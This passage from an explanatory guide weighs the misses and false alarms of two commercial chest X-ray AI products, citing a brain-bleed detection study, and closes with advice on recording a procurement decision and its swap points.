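The figures for the last two findings are much less certain. Only 20 patients' X-rays or lung regions in the pneumothorax test were positive, and the difference in misses could be due to chance, so the true swap point might be far higher than 73. For airspace disease, W has slightly fewer errors of both kinds, but neither difference is statistically significant. When the researchers counted patients instead of individual abnormalities, W still raised fewer false alarms, but V caught more of the disease.

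A hospital that buys one product for all five findings has to add up the errors across them. V has 602 misses and 657 false alarms, against 784 and 834 for W. V is therefore better whatever the weights on misses and false alarms, provided that each weight is the same for every finding. If every other miss counted as 10 false alarms, a missed pneumothorax would have to count as more than about 409 false alarms to put W ahead.

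These totals come from patients who were ill enough to need a CT scan. Visible nodules made up 15% of the cases in the nodule test. If they made up only 1% and the error rates stayed the same, the swap point for nodules would rise from 1.3 to about 23, so a clinic that sees mostly healthy people might prefer W for this finding.

The better model can also depend on the type of X-ray. For pleural effusion, W was more accurate on standard X-rays (89.6% vs. 86.8%), but V was more accurate on portable ones (78.0% vs. 66.8%). An intensive care unit, which relies on portable machines, could therefore need a different product from an outpatient clinic.

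Buyers cannot use the study to choose a product, because the researchers could not disclose the vendors' names or software versions. They also tested both products only at the manufacturers' default thresholds, since adjustable thresholds and probability scores were not available for both products. W's 383 false alarms for pneumothorax may be partly due to a low threshold. A hospital could check this by running the same test under a contract that gives it the scores.

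The weights don't affect the choice when one model makes fewer errors of every kind. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested programs that detect bleeding in the brain on about 3,900 scans. The best one missed 17 bleeds and raised 39 false alarms, while the next best missed 64 and raised 94. A hospital would need the weights only to work out how much more to pay for the better program. If a missed bleed counted as 10 false alarms, the difference would equal 47 × 10 + 55 = 525 false alarms.

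### Recording the decision

The agency should keep a short record of its cost ranges and who set them, the rule, the test cases, both products' error counts and thresholds, the prices, and the swap point. A leaderboard should publish much of the same information about a fragile ranking, but a buyer should also record what would make it reconsider.

For the first office, with prices equal and a false alarm costing €30, the agency should reconsider choosing A if the average miss turns out to cost less than €735. If the average miss costs €1,050, or 35 times as much as a false alarm, the agency should reconsider if fewer than about 1.4% of invoices are incorrect. Staff can check both figures in ordinary payment records when the contract comes up for renewal.
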